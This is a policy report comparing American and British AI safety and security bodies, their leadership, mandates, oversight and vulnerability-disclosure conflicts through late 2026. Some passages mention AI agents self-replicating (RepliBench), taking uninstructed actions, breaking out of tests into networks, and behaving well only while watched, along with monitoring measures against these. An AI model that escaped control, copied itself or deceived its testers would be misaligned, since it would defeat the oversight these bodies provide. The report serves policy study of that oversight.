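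The Force's report is due on 1 February 2027 if the 120 days run from the announcement. The charter allows the Force's work to be extended or moved elsewhere, according to TechRadar's *Elon Musk is renaming SpaceXAI to match Trump's new ‘Super Intelligence Force’*. The report could recommend a larger role for the NSA, a revived CAISI or something new. The Force itself has very little insulation, because no law establishes it and Trump can replace its chairman or close it at any time.

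### The five measures side by side

The table covers January 2025 to early December 2026. It also includes the Pentagon's main AI office, now called the Super Intelligence Office, which promotes AI across the armed forces.

| Body | Leader | Staff | Money | Mandate | Freedom to publish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI | First director left; a successor removed after four days; vacant in November 2026 | Kept key technical staff; total not public | Steady at $10m a year, plus a loan in 2026 | Changed in 2025; minor role in the June 2026 order | Assessments halted in June 2026, partly resumed |
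| CISA | Three acting directors, none confirmed | Lost about a third | White House proposed a further $700m cut | Grew in June 2026 | Continued |
| NSA as a whole | Director and deputy removed; 11 months under an acting director | Lost thousands, probably a small share | Secret | Grew in June 2026 | Continued for advice and warnings |
| AI Security Center | Same chief until at least late 2025 | Unknown | Unknown | Largely unchanged, with tasks added | Guidance continued |
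| Pentagon's AI office | New chief in January 2026 | Unknown | New contracts continued, including one for $821m | Same programmes, under a different under secretary since August 2025 | Not comparable |

According to ExecutiveGov's *DOW CDAO Rebrands as Super Intelligence Office*, the previous chief of the Pentagon's AI office left to work on missile defence, so the change of leader may have had nothing to do with politics.

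Some of the cells are less comparable than they look. CAISI lost the freedom to publish test results on American models, but the AI Security Center's public output has always been guidance, so it had no such results to suppress. If the White House had ordered the NSA to withhold an awkward finding about a model, nobody outside would know. The NSA can still issue public warnings in its own field. CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses* reported that in early December the agency called new AI discoveries about encryption a "significant threat" in its own release, on the same day as a calmer joint statement with CISA and the national cyber director. The warning was about what attackers might do with AI, which suited the administration's priorities, and it named no company's product as dangerous.

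### Institutions, leaders and agendas

All the bodies in the table still exist, including the civilian institute, so their survival since 2025 is no reason to prefer security agencies.

The security side was no better than the civilian side at keeping its leaders. Trump removed the head of the NSA, the largest American spy agency, as easily as he might have removed the head of a small office at NIST, and the agency then waited almost a year for a replacement. Rank seems to have mattered more than the kind of agency. Mammen at the NSA and Christiano at CAISI were both career or technical staff a few levels down, and both kept their jobs through the transition. Burns is the exception, since few people outside the field had heard of him, but he held the top post at a centre that had become politically sensitive.

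The security side has the better record of keeping its agenda. Lutnick told CAISI to change its priorities in 2025, and the White House sidelined it in 2026, while the AI Security Center had much the same job throughout. But the center may have kept that job because Trump agreed with it, rather than because it was insulated from politics. Both presidents wanted to protect military networks and keep American models away from China, whereas AI safety as Biden's officials understood it was not a priority for Trump.

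A unit's political insulation is only properly tested when the government dislikes what the unit is doing. The NSA has faced something like this once in recent times, after Edward Snowden's leaks in 2013. Congress passed a law in 2015 ending the agency's bulk collection of Americans' phone records, though the agency kept its budget and standing. If a future president or Congress decided that a spy agency should not judge commercial AI models, the designation power could also be removed, and faster, since it rests only on an executive order.

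Legislation would protect a unit's existence and duties better than its staffing. Representative Jay Obernolte's bill would write CAISI and its duties into law, and the House intelligence bill would do the same for the AI Security Center. A president could then no longer abolish either unit by order or rewrite its duties by memorandum. But CISA lost a third of its staff even though it has been established in statute since 2018.

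### Britain's change of government

In Britain, Labour replaced the Conservatives in government in July 2024, eight months after the Conservatives founded the AI Safety Institute. The institute kept its chairman, Ian Hogarth, an investor the Conservatives had appointed, and continued testing models. But it lost some of the computing power it might have had when Labour shelved £1.3 billion of Conservative computing plans in August 2024. These included an expansion of the national AI research computers, to which the institute had priority access.

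The larger change came in February 2025, when ministers renamed the UK institute the AI Security Institute and said it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. This was seven months after the British election but three weeks after Trump's inauguration, so American politics may have influenced the change more than British politics did. Since then the institute has moved closer to the security agencies and the prime minister. Transformer reported that a former chief AI officer at GCHQ became its interim director in September 2025, and that its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, also advises the prime minister on AI.

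Anne Keast-Butler, whom the Conservatives had chosen as GCHQ's director in 2023, stayed in the post after the election. Four months after the vote, Labour launched LASR with GCHQ as a partner. In Britain, therefore, a civilian institute and a security agency both remained in good condition after a change of ruling party.

Two differences between British and American politics probably explain much of this, and neither has much to do with whether a unit belongs to a spy agency. Senior British civil servants stay when ministers change, while an American president brings in thousands of political appointees. The two main British parties also largely agreed about AI testing in 2024, while Trump had campaigned on scrapping Biden's AI policy.

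Two changes of government and a handful of units cannot establish how much a unit's political safety depends on whether it sits in a civilian or a security agency. The American units were not independent cases, because the same president and a few of his advisers decided what happened to all of them. The NSA is also older, larger and more useful to the White House than CAISI, and any of these differences could explain why they fared differently. The comparison also depends on how CISA is classified. Counting it as civilian makes the civilian side look much more vulnerable, while counting it as a security agency makes the security side look worse than CAISI.

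A few cases can still refute a strong claim. Haugh's dismissal shows that a security agency's leaders are not safe from politics, and CAISI's steady budget shows that a civilian unit does not always lose its funding when the other party wins. Germany is less informative, because its cyber agency, the BSI, has never had to serve a government hostile to its AI work. The government that took office in May 2025 gave the BSI a leading part in a new AI institute the following year.

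The US units will face their next political test before the 2028 presidential election. Democrats won majorities in Congress in November 2026, according to Engadget's *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026). The new Congress meets on 3 January 2027, and the bills that would write CAISI and the AI Security Center into law will lapse that day unless the outgoing Congress passes them first.

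## Which risks security agencies study and which they leave out

The AI Security Center's mandate survived a change of president partly because it is narrow. Neither Biden nor Trump asked the centre to study discrimination by AI or job losses. Critics expect such subjects to get little attention when intelligence and defence agencies take the lead on AI. Scholars of international relations call the underlying process securitization.

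### Declaring a threat

*Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998), by Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde, is the standard account of how leaders get other people to treat a danger as a matter of survival. It sets aside whether the danger is real. The three are the best-known members of what other scholars call the Copenhagen School.

Critical Legal Thinking's *Key Concept* (2025), an introduction to securitization theory, describes how a "securitizing actor", usually a minister or someone of similar standing, declares that something faces a threat to its existence. The thing under threat, the "referent object", is often the state but can be an industry, a national identity or an animal species. The actor then has to persuade an audience, which may be the public or other political and military leaders. If the audience accepts the claim, the actor can take emergency measures that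 ordinary rules would not allow, such as special powers or force. Without that acceptance, the declaration is only a "securitizing move".

Whether governments treat a danger as a security threat does not depend on its size. Road accidents kill far more people each year than terrorism does, but governments handle road deaths through ordinary transport policy, while they have used terrorism to justify wars and mass surveillance since 2001.

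Wæver's earlier chapter, *Securitization and Desecuritization*, compared saying "security" to making a promise or a bet, because saying the word is itself an act. An official who uses it claims a right to use any means necessary against the danger. Wæver warned that people in power can exploit this to take control of an issue. He also doubted that treating a problem such as environmental damage as a security matter always helps, because the word suggests an enemy and gives the state the leading role. Some critics of the theory disagree and think climate change is so dangerous that governments ought to securitize it.

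Other scholars pay more attention to office routine than to dramatic declarations. They argue that an issue can become a security matter simply because police and intelligence staff start handling it every day. American policy in June 2026 had elements of both. The executive order on frontier models gave the NSA a new task, with deadlines and voluntary participation, and suspended no rules. Ten days later the Commerce Department told Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals' access to two of its models, which was much closer to an emergency measure.

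### Threats, risks and AI policy

Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells (2025) give the fullest application of securitization theory to American AI policy in *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence*. They coded 25 texts by officials, technical experts and journalists, and found two ways of treating AI as a security issue. Threat-based texts name an adversary and call for urgent, exceptional action. Risk-based texts describe conditions that could lead to harm and recommend precautions, such as testing and monitoring. In ordinary politics, by contrast, people weigh a technology's benefits against its harms.

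One study compared Biden's 2023 executive order on AI with a report by the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which advised the president and Congress. Military themes made up 10.67% of the coded passages in the commission's report and 1.60% in Biden's order. Regulation made up 3.34% of the passages in the report and 20.32% in the order. The report mentioned China 696 times.

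A national security commission wrote about the military, as one would expect. The researchers think an institution's mandate shapes how it describes AI, but they also noted that most of the threat-based documents came from Trump's first term and most of the risk-based ones from Biden's. With so few texts, they could not separate the effect of the mandate from that of the administration.

Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells argue that a government that acts only for its own security can still make other countries safer. If Washington makes AI companies guard their models against Chinese spies, criminals will find those models harder to steal too. They compare this with biological weapons, which states first gave up out of self-interest and only later banned by treaty. But a government that mainly wants to beat a rival has reason to militarise AI, spend more on the race and take less care. The effect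 therefore depends on which danger the government is worried about. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells prefer to manage risks through normal regulation, without routinely invoking security.

Guo and Zhang (2026), in *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities*, compared official texts from the European Union, the United States and China by measuring which terms appeared within 15 words of "safety" more often than chance would predict. The strongest association was with "health" in the European texts, "robustness" in the American ones and "stability" in the Chinese ones. Chinese has a single word, *anquan*, for both safety and security, so a Chinese ministry could not have renamed an institute as Britain did in 2025, when its AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute.

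Guo and Zhang conclude that the EU, the US and China use the same terms to regulate different things. Some of the contrast comes from the kinds of document they compare. The EU's AI Act, for example, covers certification because it is a product law. Their American texts also include Biden's 2023 order, which Trump revoked. Still, China treats political content as a security matter, which shows that a security framing can add risks, in this case speech, as well as leave them out.

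*High vs. Low AGI* (2025) predicts that leaders will find it easier to convince people that abstract future AI is a security threat than that everyday products are, because nobody has direct experience of future AI that contradicts the warning. The events of 2026 fit this prediction poorly, since Claude Mythos was a real product with measured hacking ability and it led to a presidential order within two months.

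### What the four bodies cover

In NSPM-11, Trump defined "AI security" as "the application of appropriate protection mechanisms across the AI technology stack", which runs from chips and data to finished applications. The purpose is to "ensure the confidentiality, integrity, and availability of AI systems, from design through deployment" (section 6 of the White House text).

Computer security traditionally aims for confidentiality, integrity and availability, which mean that nobody reads, alters or shuts down a system without permission. A model can meet all three conditions and still give a customer instructions for making a nerve agent, so covering the harm a model can do to people requires a different definition.

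The table compares what the bodies have said publicly about their work. "Not named" means a risk does not appear in a body's public remit or main publications. Its staff may still study the risk, perhaps in secret.

| Risk | AI Security Center | LASR | CAISI | UK AISI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattack using AI | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Biological and chemical weapons | Not named | Not named | Yes | Yes |
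| Theft of models | Yes, a core task | Partly, through firms that protect software | Partly, in guidance | Not named |
| Tampering with models | Yes, a core task | Yes, a core task | Yes, including backdoors | Partly, in research on poisoned training data |
| Loss of human control | Partly, in guidance from October 2026 | Not named | Partly, in guidance from October 2026 | Yes |
| Bias | Not named | Not named | Not named | Dropped in February 2025 |
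| Harm to jobs | Not named | Not named | Not named | Not named |
| Concentration of power | Not named | Not named | Not named | Not named |

The two security bodies concentrate on attackers, and the two civilian institutes also study weapons risks. Bias, jobs and concentration of power are outside all four remits, so giving the work to a civilian institute would not by itself bring them back into scope. A government can reasonably leave the study of jobs to its labour economists. The gap matters more if ministers treat a report from one of these bodies as a full account of what AI might do.

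NSPM-11 does address bias, but only the political kind. Trump barred the security agencies from using AI to "embed ideological bias", but he did not mention errors such as a vetting tool wrongly flagging people from one ethnic group more often than others. An intelligence agency has its own reasons to care about such errors, because a model that misreads one dialect will produce bad intelligence about the people who speak it, though staff would probably treat this as an accuracy problem.

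Concentration of power is a harder subject for a security agency. In NSPM-11, Trump addressed one side of it by complaining of dependence on single vendors. The other side is the power that advanced AI could give the state over its citizens. The memorandum forbids unlawful surveillance, but none of the four bodies has the job of studying how this danger might grow, and if the NSA were given that job, it would be studying a danger it could itself create.

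### From AI Safety Institute to AI Security Institute

Britain's institute is the clearest case of a civilian body taking on a security label. Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, announced the new name on 14 February 2025 at the Munich Security Conference, an annual meeting of political and military leaders. In *Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference*, he rejected "the doomsayers and the pessimists" and promised growth, but said none of it was possible without dealing with AI's risks.

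In the theory's terms, Kyle's speech was a mild securitizing move. He warned a security audience about people who might use AI against British institutions and "way of life". But he asked for no emergency powers, and the institute went on testing models by voluntary agreement, so the speech fits the risk-based pattern better than the threat-based one.

The UK government dropped two subjects, announcing in the press release *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* that the institute would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech". Ten days later, Kyle (2025) told Chi Onwurah, chair of the Commons science committee, in a letter that his department was handling those matters elsewhere. He mentioned the Fairness Innovation Challenge, which supports ways of reducing bias, and the department's work on AI assurance (checking that organisations use AI responsibly).

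Kyle also added a criminal misuse team, which would work with the Home Office to study crimes such as fraud and the making of child sexual abuse images. The institute would work with Dstl on models' scientific abilities and draw on the NCSC's expertise. Kyle told it to test models from any country, whether open or closed.

It is less clear how much of this was new. In the press release Kyle said the institute's work "won't change", and he told Parliament that the name better reflected "the priorities that they have always focused on" (Kyle, 2025). Ian Hogarth, the institute's chairman, also said that the focus had been on security from the start. This fairly describes the tests the institute had published, which mostly concerned weapons, hacking, agents and safeguards. But the government's founding paper of November 2023 had also listed biased outputs and systemic discrimination among the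 subjects for evaluation, though little came of that part of the plan.

Critics objected to both the omission and the new partners. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of data and AI, was "deeply concerned", according to The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*. The AI Now Institute's *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute Transition* (2025) describes the Dstl partnership as a turn towards military and intelligence uses of frontier AI. The campaigning research group considers these uses dangerous in themselves because the models have security flaws. By December 2026, public evidence showed the institute testing models for dangers, not preparing them for the battlefield, though most of its work with Dstl is not public.

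### What happened to the research

Research areas are a better measure than the number of papers published before and after February 2025. Those counts would be misleading because the institute was growing quickly, and papers from that spring reported work that had begun under the old name.

The institute's founding paper set out four areas of risk: dangerous capabilities such as help with weapons and hacking, effects on society, the security of AI systems, and loss of control. All four were still recognisable in the research agenda that the institute published in May 2025, but loss of control was now divided into several programmes and criminal misuse was a separate area. The work on society now covered human influence and society's resilience, and no longer mentioned discrimination.

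The UK's AI Security Institute kept studying wider risks after ministers changed its name from the AI Safety Institute in February 2025. RepliBench, which its researchers published that April, tests whether an AI agent could copy itself to other computers and keep running there. In July the institute launched the Alignment Project, a £15 million fund for research on making AI systems do what people intend. The fund is better evidence than RepliBench, because the institute was committing new money to the subject five months after the name change. Its researchers also worked on a large study of how well chatbots change people's political opinions, a subject uncomfortably close to freedom of speech.

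The AI Security Institute's work has therefore not changed in step with its name. In 2026 it still described its mission as giving governments "a scientific understanding of the risks posed by advanced AI", with no mention of security. The real loss was the fairness work the institute might have done. Kyle's assurance that his department would cover that work has also weakened, because the government has since moved the institute to the Cabinet Office. Different ministers are probably now responsible for bias and security risks.

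### Does a security framing crowd out loss of control?

Security agencies are organised around adversaries, and a model that escapes human control may have no adversary behind it. This is the best reason to expect them to neglect the problem. An agency could fully follow NSPM-11's definition of AI security and never ask whether a model was pursuing goals that nobody gave it.

*Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) argues that the race to build military AI weakens long-established principles of safety engineering, under which many AI systems would count as unsafe for military use. Trump's demand that staff get the newest models "without delay" creates that kind of pressure. But he also required testing, and told agencies to prioritise research on "controllability" (the ability to monitor and correct a system) and "steerability" (the ability to shape its behaviour towards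 set objectives). Steerability is close to what AI researchers call alignment. The research depends on available funding, and the requirement covers the government's own systems, not commercial models in general.

Britain provides the strongest evidence against crowding out. In the statement defending the new name, Kyle also warned that risks might come "from the models themselves", citing the 2025 International AI Safety Report. In October 2026 the government announced preparations for serious incidents involving autonomous systems as part of a package on national defences, according to WAM's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026). The same month, the NSA signed the joint guidance on agents that take "uninstructed" actions.

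These examples show that security institutions can deal with loss of control, but not that they would have taken it up unprompted. The British institute worked on the subject from its founding, and the NSA joined in after a summer in which AI agents broke into real computer networks. By then, loss of control looked like the intrusions the NSA already knew how to handle. The guidance also mostly recommends network defences. According to The Vanguard USA, for example, developers should route an agent's internet traffic through a monitored gateway and plant decoys that reveal when it strays.

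Such measures would help against an agent that breaks out of a test. They would do little about a model that behaves well only while testers are watching, or about officials who gradually hand over decisions until nobody can easily take them back. An agency is likely to notice a breakout because it sets off alarms. For the other two failures, it needs researchers who study models' goals and how people come to depend on models, and UK AISI is the only one of the four bodies publicly known to have them.

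### Did the word "security" bring money and support?

Some people welcome the security framing because they think governments will fund security but not safety. ORF Middle East, part of an Indian think tank, argues that a focus on security may also speed up regulation, since safety rules can take years of consultation, as the EU's AI Act did.

The June 2026 order seems to support the point, since Trump signed it eight weeks after Anthropic announced Mythos. But the order leaves companies free to decline, while the AI Act binds companies throughout the EU. Governments can usually set up a voluntary scheme faster than they can pass a law, whatever they call it. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells also point out that companies in aviation and pharmaceuticals already have to report test results to regulators routinely. Those requirements did not depend on declaring an emergency.

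Britain at first gave more money to AI safety than to AI security. In 2023 the government gave £100 million to the taskforce that became the AI Safety Institute, about twelve times what the Laboratory for AI Security Research (LASR) received at its launch the following year. Canada and Australia also funded institutes with "safety" in their names. The US institute continued to receive $10 million a year after it dropped "safety" from its name and became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

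Supporters of the security framing have better evidence from 2026. By then the Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* had moved the British institute to the centre of government, in the same department as the prime minister's new AI taskforce. In October ministers promised it another £120 million. However, the institute had taken its new name 20 months earlier, and the promise followed Mythos and a series of widely reported AI break-ins, which would probably have made the Treasury more willing to fund it under either name. The reorganisation also moved AI strategy and the civil service's use of AI to the Cabinet Office, so the institute's move is weak evidence that ministers were rewarding a security body.

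The security framing may have done more to protect the British institute politically. Fortune (2025) reported Kyle's announcement alongside the Trump administration's calls for less caution about AI. The institute depends on American companies for access to models, and keeping "Safety" in its name would plausibly have made it an easier target in Washington. However, there is no way to observe what would have happened to it under its old name.

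A security label can also give a civilian body channels it would otherwise lack. Britain and Canada first agreed to cooperate on testing in May 2024, in what they called the Science of AI Safety Partnership. When they renewed the agreement in October 2026, they called it an AI security partnership, according to the Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026). Canada's institute is still called the AI Safety Institute. The partnership still joins the two civilian institutes and covers evaluation methods, but the governments now also plan to pass sensitive reports through the Five Eyes.

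## Oversight and conflicts of interest

The British and Canadian institutes do much of their work publicly, but few people will be able to check the reports they share through the Five Eyes. Security units work in secret nearly all the time, so only a few bodies whose members or staff are allowed to read classified papers can check them.

### Who can look inside

| Overseer | Access | Main powers | Main weakness |
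|---|---|---|---|
| House and Senate intelligence committees | The law requires the president to keep them "fully and currently informed" | Write laws, recommend budgets, summon witnesses | Members can rarely discuss what they learn with outside experts |
| NSA's inspector general | The agency's own records | Audits, investigations, reports to Congress | The president can dismiss the holder |
| Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits for Congress | Little access to core intelligence work | Audits and public reports | Agencies can often refuse it |
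| Britain's Intelligence and Security Committee | Secret evidence from ministers and agency heads | Inquiries and reports to Parliament | Very few staff |
| Britain's Investigatory Powers Commissioner, a senior judge | Documents about covert powers, which he can demand | Approves warrants, inspects agencies | Covers surveillance and hacking, not the testing of models |

The GAO could audit CAISI fairly easily. It has less freedom to audit intelligence agencies, because a 2011 directive from the director of national intelligence generally excludes their collection, analysis and funding from its reviews. Testing a commercial model for hacking ability does not obviously fall into any of these categories, so the GAO might have a case for auditing the NSA's benchmark if Congress asked it to.

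Inspectors general work inside an agency but also report to Congress. In 2022, before the AI Security Center existed, the inspectors general of the NSA and the Pentagon jointly reviewed the NSA's adoption of AI. Their independence has since suffered. In January 2025 Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general, including the Pentagon's, Robert Storch, previously the NSA's inspector general. A federal judge later found that the dismissals broke the law but did not reinstate anyone. The defence secretary can also stop the Pentagon's inspector general from investigating intelligence matters, though he must tell Congress.

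The prime minister nominates the nine members of Britain's Intelligence and Security Committee from both houses of Parliament. Before the committee publishes a report, the agencies can ask it to remove passages. If it refuses and an agency expects serious damage to national security, the agency's head must argue the case in person. The committee marks each cut with asterisks. The prime minister then checks the report before Parliament receives it.

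The Intelligence and Security Committee had about 15 staff and £1.84 million a year when Parliament expanded its role in 2013. By 2024–25 it had nine staff and £1.425 million, while the organisations it oversees were spending about £3 billion a year more than in 2014. The Cabinet Office employs the committee's staff and sets its budget, even though the committee oversees two of that department's units. Members complained of "continued interference" and said the committee had at times been unable to do its statutory work. They welcomed the "first signs of action" on these problems in the *ISC Annual Report 2023–2025 Press Notice* (2025).

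The Investigatory Powers Commissioner's Office (IPCO) has more direct power. The commissioner's judges must approve warrants for hacking into devices and networks, and in 2024 they refused eight of the 3,036 targeted hacking applications they considered from police and intelligence agencies. The commissioner can also compel agencies to hand over documents. According to IPCO's *Annual Report of the Investigatory Powers Commissioner 2024* (2025), the Foreign Office refused to show him some papers after an inspection in November 2023, and the foreign secretary backed the refusal. It was the first time any public authority had refused him. He got the papers in September 2024, after a change of government and a formal demand.

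An overseer who wins an argument with an agency does not always change its behaviour. The commissioner also concluded that MI5 and GCHQ had breached a code of practice by inviting telecoms companies to hand over customer data voluntarily. He accepted that the rule was hard to follow, and the government later deleted it.

### What the overseers have asked about AI

The American committees' interest in AI is most visible in their bills, including the House proposal to write the AI Security Center into law. They do much of their other work in closed session, and an inspector general's review of the hacking benchmark could be entirely secret. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether an overseer has looked and found nothing or has not looked.

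More is publicly known about the British bodies. As of March 2025, the Intelligence and Security Committee had two inquiries under way, on Iran and on cloud computing, and none on AI. The cloud inquiry is relevant to AI because agencies may run large models on a commercial provider's computers, but it was already nearly four years old. The Iran inquiry took almost four years from start to publication, during which developers released several generations of models.

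The Intelligence and Security Committee did not exist from the end of May 2024 until mid-December, because Parliament dissolved for an election and the new one was slow to appoint members. The government launched LASR, with GCHQ as a partner, during this period. GCHQ's part in LASR falls within the committee's remit, but the universities and companies involved presumably fall outside it. The committee says its remit now also includes the National Cyber Force, Britain's offensive cyber unit.

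IPCO has looked at AI more directly, publishing two documents on it that spring after defining which AI systems are relevant to its inspectors (IPCO, 2025). Those systems include tools that help officials apply for warrants, analyse the data that a warrant produces, or decide when to delete it. If GCHQ used a commercial model to sort intercepted messages, the commissioner could inspect it. But he would have no obvious reason to get involved if the NCSC only assessed how dangerous the same model would be in a criminal's hands, without using any covert power. IPCO promised to say more about AI in its next annual report.

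IPCO also found in 2023 that MI5 and GCHQ could not locate a considerable number of USB sticks, laptops and similar devices, some of which might have held top-secret material. Most had encryption or a PIN, and both agencies have since tightened their record-keeping. But a developer deciding whether to lend an intelligence agency an unreleased model might reasonably ask about the missing devices.

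### Checks on the civilian institutes

More people can scrutinise civilian institutes than intelligence agencies, but they have fewer powers to do so. Anyone can ask NIST for documents under the Freedom of Information Act, although officials can withhold a company's trade secrets. The same law covers the NSA, but a 1959 statute lets the agency withhold almost anything about its activities, and it often declines even to confirm that a document exists. Britain's Freedom of Information Act covers UK AISI but not GCHQ. It also exempts information that GCHQ has supplied to other bodies, so some of UK AISI's files become harder to obtain when it works with GCHQ.

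Ministers answer for UK AISI in public. Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, gave evidence to the Joint Committee on Human Rights in an inquiry that also questioned Google, Meta and Microsoft. He appeared again on 8 July in the Business and Trade Committee's *Artificial Intelligence, business and the future of the workforce* (2026). Members of Parliament can also submit written questions. In one exchange, recorded in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a member asked how the government defined loss of control over AI, and Narayan referred to the institute's research in his reply. Parallel Parliament also records a March question about how the institute learns of incidents involving AI in critical infrastructure.

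Ordinary committees can also question the security side, or at least its more public arm. The chair of the Treasury Committee wrote to the NCSC about frontier models on 25 June 2026, and the committee's *Correspondence from the Chair to the National Cyber Security Centre* (2026) appeared on Parliament's website in September. The NCSC can discuss its advice to banks in such an exchange, but is unlikely to explain what GCHQ's hackers do with the same models.

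Outside scientists provide a further check, since they can read UK AISI's papers, criticise its methods and repeat some of the tests. This depends on the institute being free to publish, and CAISI's halted assessments show how quickly a government can remove that freedom. But the halt soon became public, and a similar order to the NSA might never have done so.

### When a dangerous model is also a tool

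The NSA and GCHQ both defend their own countries' networks and break into foreign ones. A model that finds security flaws quickly is useful for both jobs, but progress on one can make the other harder.

The June order worsens the conflict of interest. Designating a model can give the government early access to it, so an agency that wants to use such models has a reason to set the threshold low. But the partners will use the model to repair flaws, possibly including ones the NSA relies on to spy, so an agency worried about losing those flaws has a reason to set the threshold high or to prefer partners who will find fewer of them. Because the threshold is secret, outsiders cannot tell which incentive is stronger, or whether either affects the director's decisions.

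Keeping a software flaw secret can cause serious harm. For several years the NSA reportedly exploited a weakness in Microsoft Windows, using a tool called EternalBlue, without telling the company. Microsoft released a fix in March 2017, apparently after a warning from the agency, and a month later a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published the stolen tool. Hackers then used it in the WannaCry attack, which disrupted about a third of NHS trusts in England, many of which had not installed the fix. In January 2020, by contrast, the NSA reported a serious Windows flaw to Microsoft and took public credit for it.

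### How governments decide whether to report a flaw

The American procedure is the Vulnerabilities Equities Process. "Equities" are the interests that different agencies have in a flaw. The White House published the rules in November 2017, and they work like this:

1. An agency that learns of a new flaw that is not publicly known submits it to a secretariat, which the NSA runs.
2. The secretariat tells the other agencies, which have five working days to say whether they have an interest in it.
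3. Agencies that disagree about what to do try to settle the matter among themselves.
4. If they cannot, a board decides, by majority vote if necessary. Its members come from the Pentagon, the CIA and civilian departments such as Commerce and the Treasury.
5. The government normally tells the software's maker within seven working days of a decision to disclose. If it keeps the flaw, the board reconsiders it each year.

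The board weighs how widely people use the product, how much damage an attacker could do, whether others are likely to find the flaw, and how valuable it is for intelligence. The government published its first count in 2025, reporting that it had disclosed 39 flaws in 2023, but it did not report how many it had kept.

Under the Equities Process that GCHQ described in 2018, a panel of technical experts considers each flaw. Harder cases go to a board chaired by a senior NCSC official, and the head of the NCSC leads a committee above that. GCHQ starts from the assumption that it will disclose a flaw, and it reviews those it keeps secret at least once a year. Defenders therefore have more formal control than in Washington, but they work for the same agency as the people who want to use the flaws. The Investigatory Powers Commissioner oversees the process, one of several duties his office has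 taken on since 2017 without extra funding.

### Flaws that AI finds

The basic American test does not depend on how an agency found a flaw, so an NSA analyst who discovers one with Claude Mythos should have to submit it just like one discovered by hand. But the procedure deals with flaws one at a time and does not cover a decision to keep quiet about a model that can find hundreds. Agreements with companies or foreign governments can also restrict what the United States may disclose, so a developer's terms for lending a model could limit disclosure. Similarly, GCHQ does not put a flaw through its own process if a foreign partner considered it before sharing it.

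The number of flaws is a more practical difficulty. Trail of Bits and OpenAI had nearly 2,000 findings from their open-source project by late October. If a government board spent half an hour on each, it would need about 1,000 hours, or six months of full-time meetings. Healey and Daniel (2026) argue in *After the Flood* that the number of AI-found flaws requires changes to the American process. Michael Daniel was President Obama's cyber security coordinator, so he knows the process first-hand.

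AI also weakens the main argument for keeping flaws secret, that others are unlikely to find them. RAND, an American research organisation, studied more than 200 secret flaws in 2017 and estimated that outsiders discover about 5.7% of a stockpile within a year. At that rate, a flaw has an 84% chance (0.943³) of staying secret for three years. If AI tools raised the yearly rate to 40%, an illustrative figure, the chance would fall to 22%. Outsiders are especially likely to find a flaw that the NSA found with a commercial model, because other customers can give the model the same task.

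Disclosure also has risks, particularly when repairs are slow. Help Net Security's *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (2026) summarises Google research on flaws disclosed up to August 2026. An AI agent found a serious flaw in BeyondTrust's remote access software, and attackers were using it within four days after the flaw was published. Half of the flaws that AI probably found would let an attacker run their own code on somebody else's computer, compared with 26% of the others. Google thinks much of this difference reflects where researchers point their AI tools. Attackers used only about one in 431 of the flaws disclosed in 2026, so most disclosures do no visible harm.

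The June order created a clearinghouse, Gold Eagle, to help AI developers and infrastructure operators find and repair flaws together. Geller (2026) reported in *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* that experts thought the government's promises for it were overblown, though it could help organisations decide what to repair first. Companies that report flaws to it will want to know whether the NSA's hackers can see a report before a repair is ready. China has required companies to report flaws to its government within 48 hours since 2021, and Microsoft has suggested that this supplies Chinese state hackers with flaws to exploit. An American scheme that raised the same suspicion would receive fewer reports.

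### Objections from civil liberties groups

The Brennan Center worries about developers' influence as much as about expertise. It points out that developers can appeal directly to Trump, and that some have made sizeable donations to him or to projects linked to him while lobbying for exemptions. A threshold in a secret document offers little protection against such pressure. The Center also notes suspicions that the Pentagon's quarrel with Anthropic played a part in the June restrictions on the company's models, which allies of the administration have denied.

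Trump's NSPM-11 replaced a Biden memorandum that came with a framework banning some uses of AI by security agencies, requiring extra scrutiny for others and setting minimum steps for managing risk. *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), by the privacy group EPIC, objects that the new memorandum has nothing equivalent. NSPM-11 does tell agencies to respect constitutional rights and privacy law, but EPIC considers this lip service because the memorandum gives them little guidance on how to do so.

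EPIC also objects to a reference to the privacy and civil liberties of "American citizens", because US law protects many non-citizens in the country too. A memorandum cannot override those protections, so the wording may change little in court, but it could matter more to an analyst who reads the memorandum and not the statutes. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board might have pursued the question, but it lost its quorum in January 2025, when Trump removed its three Democratic members.

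The Center for Democracy and Technology's complaint is the easiest to satisfy, because the White House only has to publish the testing framework. The White House did not respond to repeated requests for comment from CBS News in September or indicate when it might publish the framework.

### Proposed remedies

The Federation of American Scientists models its plan for outside assessors on FedRAMP, the government's programme for approving cloud services, in which assessors do the testing and officials make the decision. Besides Lincoln Laboratory, the plan suggests centres run by MITRE, Carnegie Mellon University and the Institute for Defense Analyses. The last is a poor choice of outside assessor because the NSA sponsors it.

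Britain has a working example in the Technology Advisory Panel, which advises the Investigatory Powers Commissioner. Computer Weekly's *Watching the watchers* describes a panel of six that includes academics, technical experts and former spies. In 2024 panel members joined inspections at MI5, MI6 and GCHQ and helped to write the commissioner's guidance on AI. Six part-time advisers could not check every model test, but they could examine the method and ask to see a sample of results. The former spies bring knowledge that outsiders lack, but their presence makes the panel look somewhat less independent.

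Public summaries would take fewer resources. Governments can publish something about secret work. The Intelligence and Security Committee's reports use asterisks in place of secret material, and the US government has published a count of the flaws it disclosed. But that count leaves out how many flaws it kept secret, so an agency could meet a requirement to publish summaries while omitting the more useful figures. An overseer would need to decide in advance what a summary of model tests must include, or the NSA would choose.

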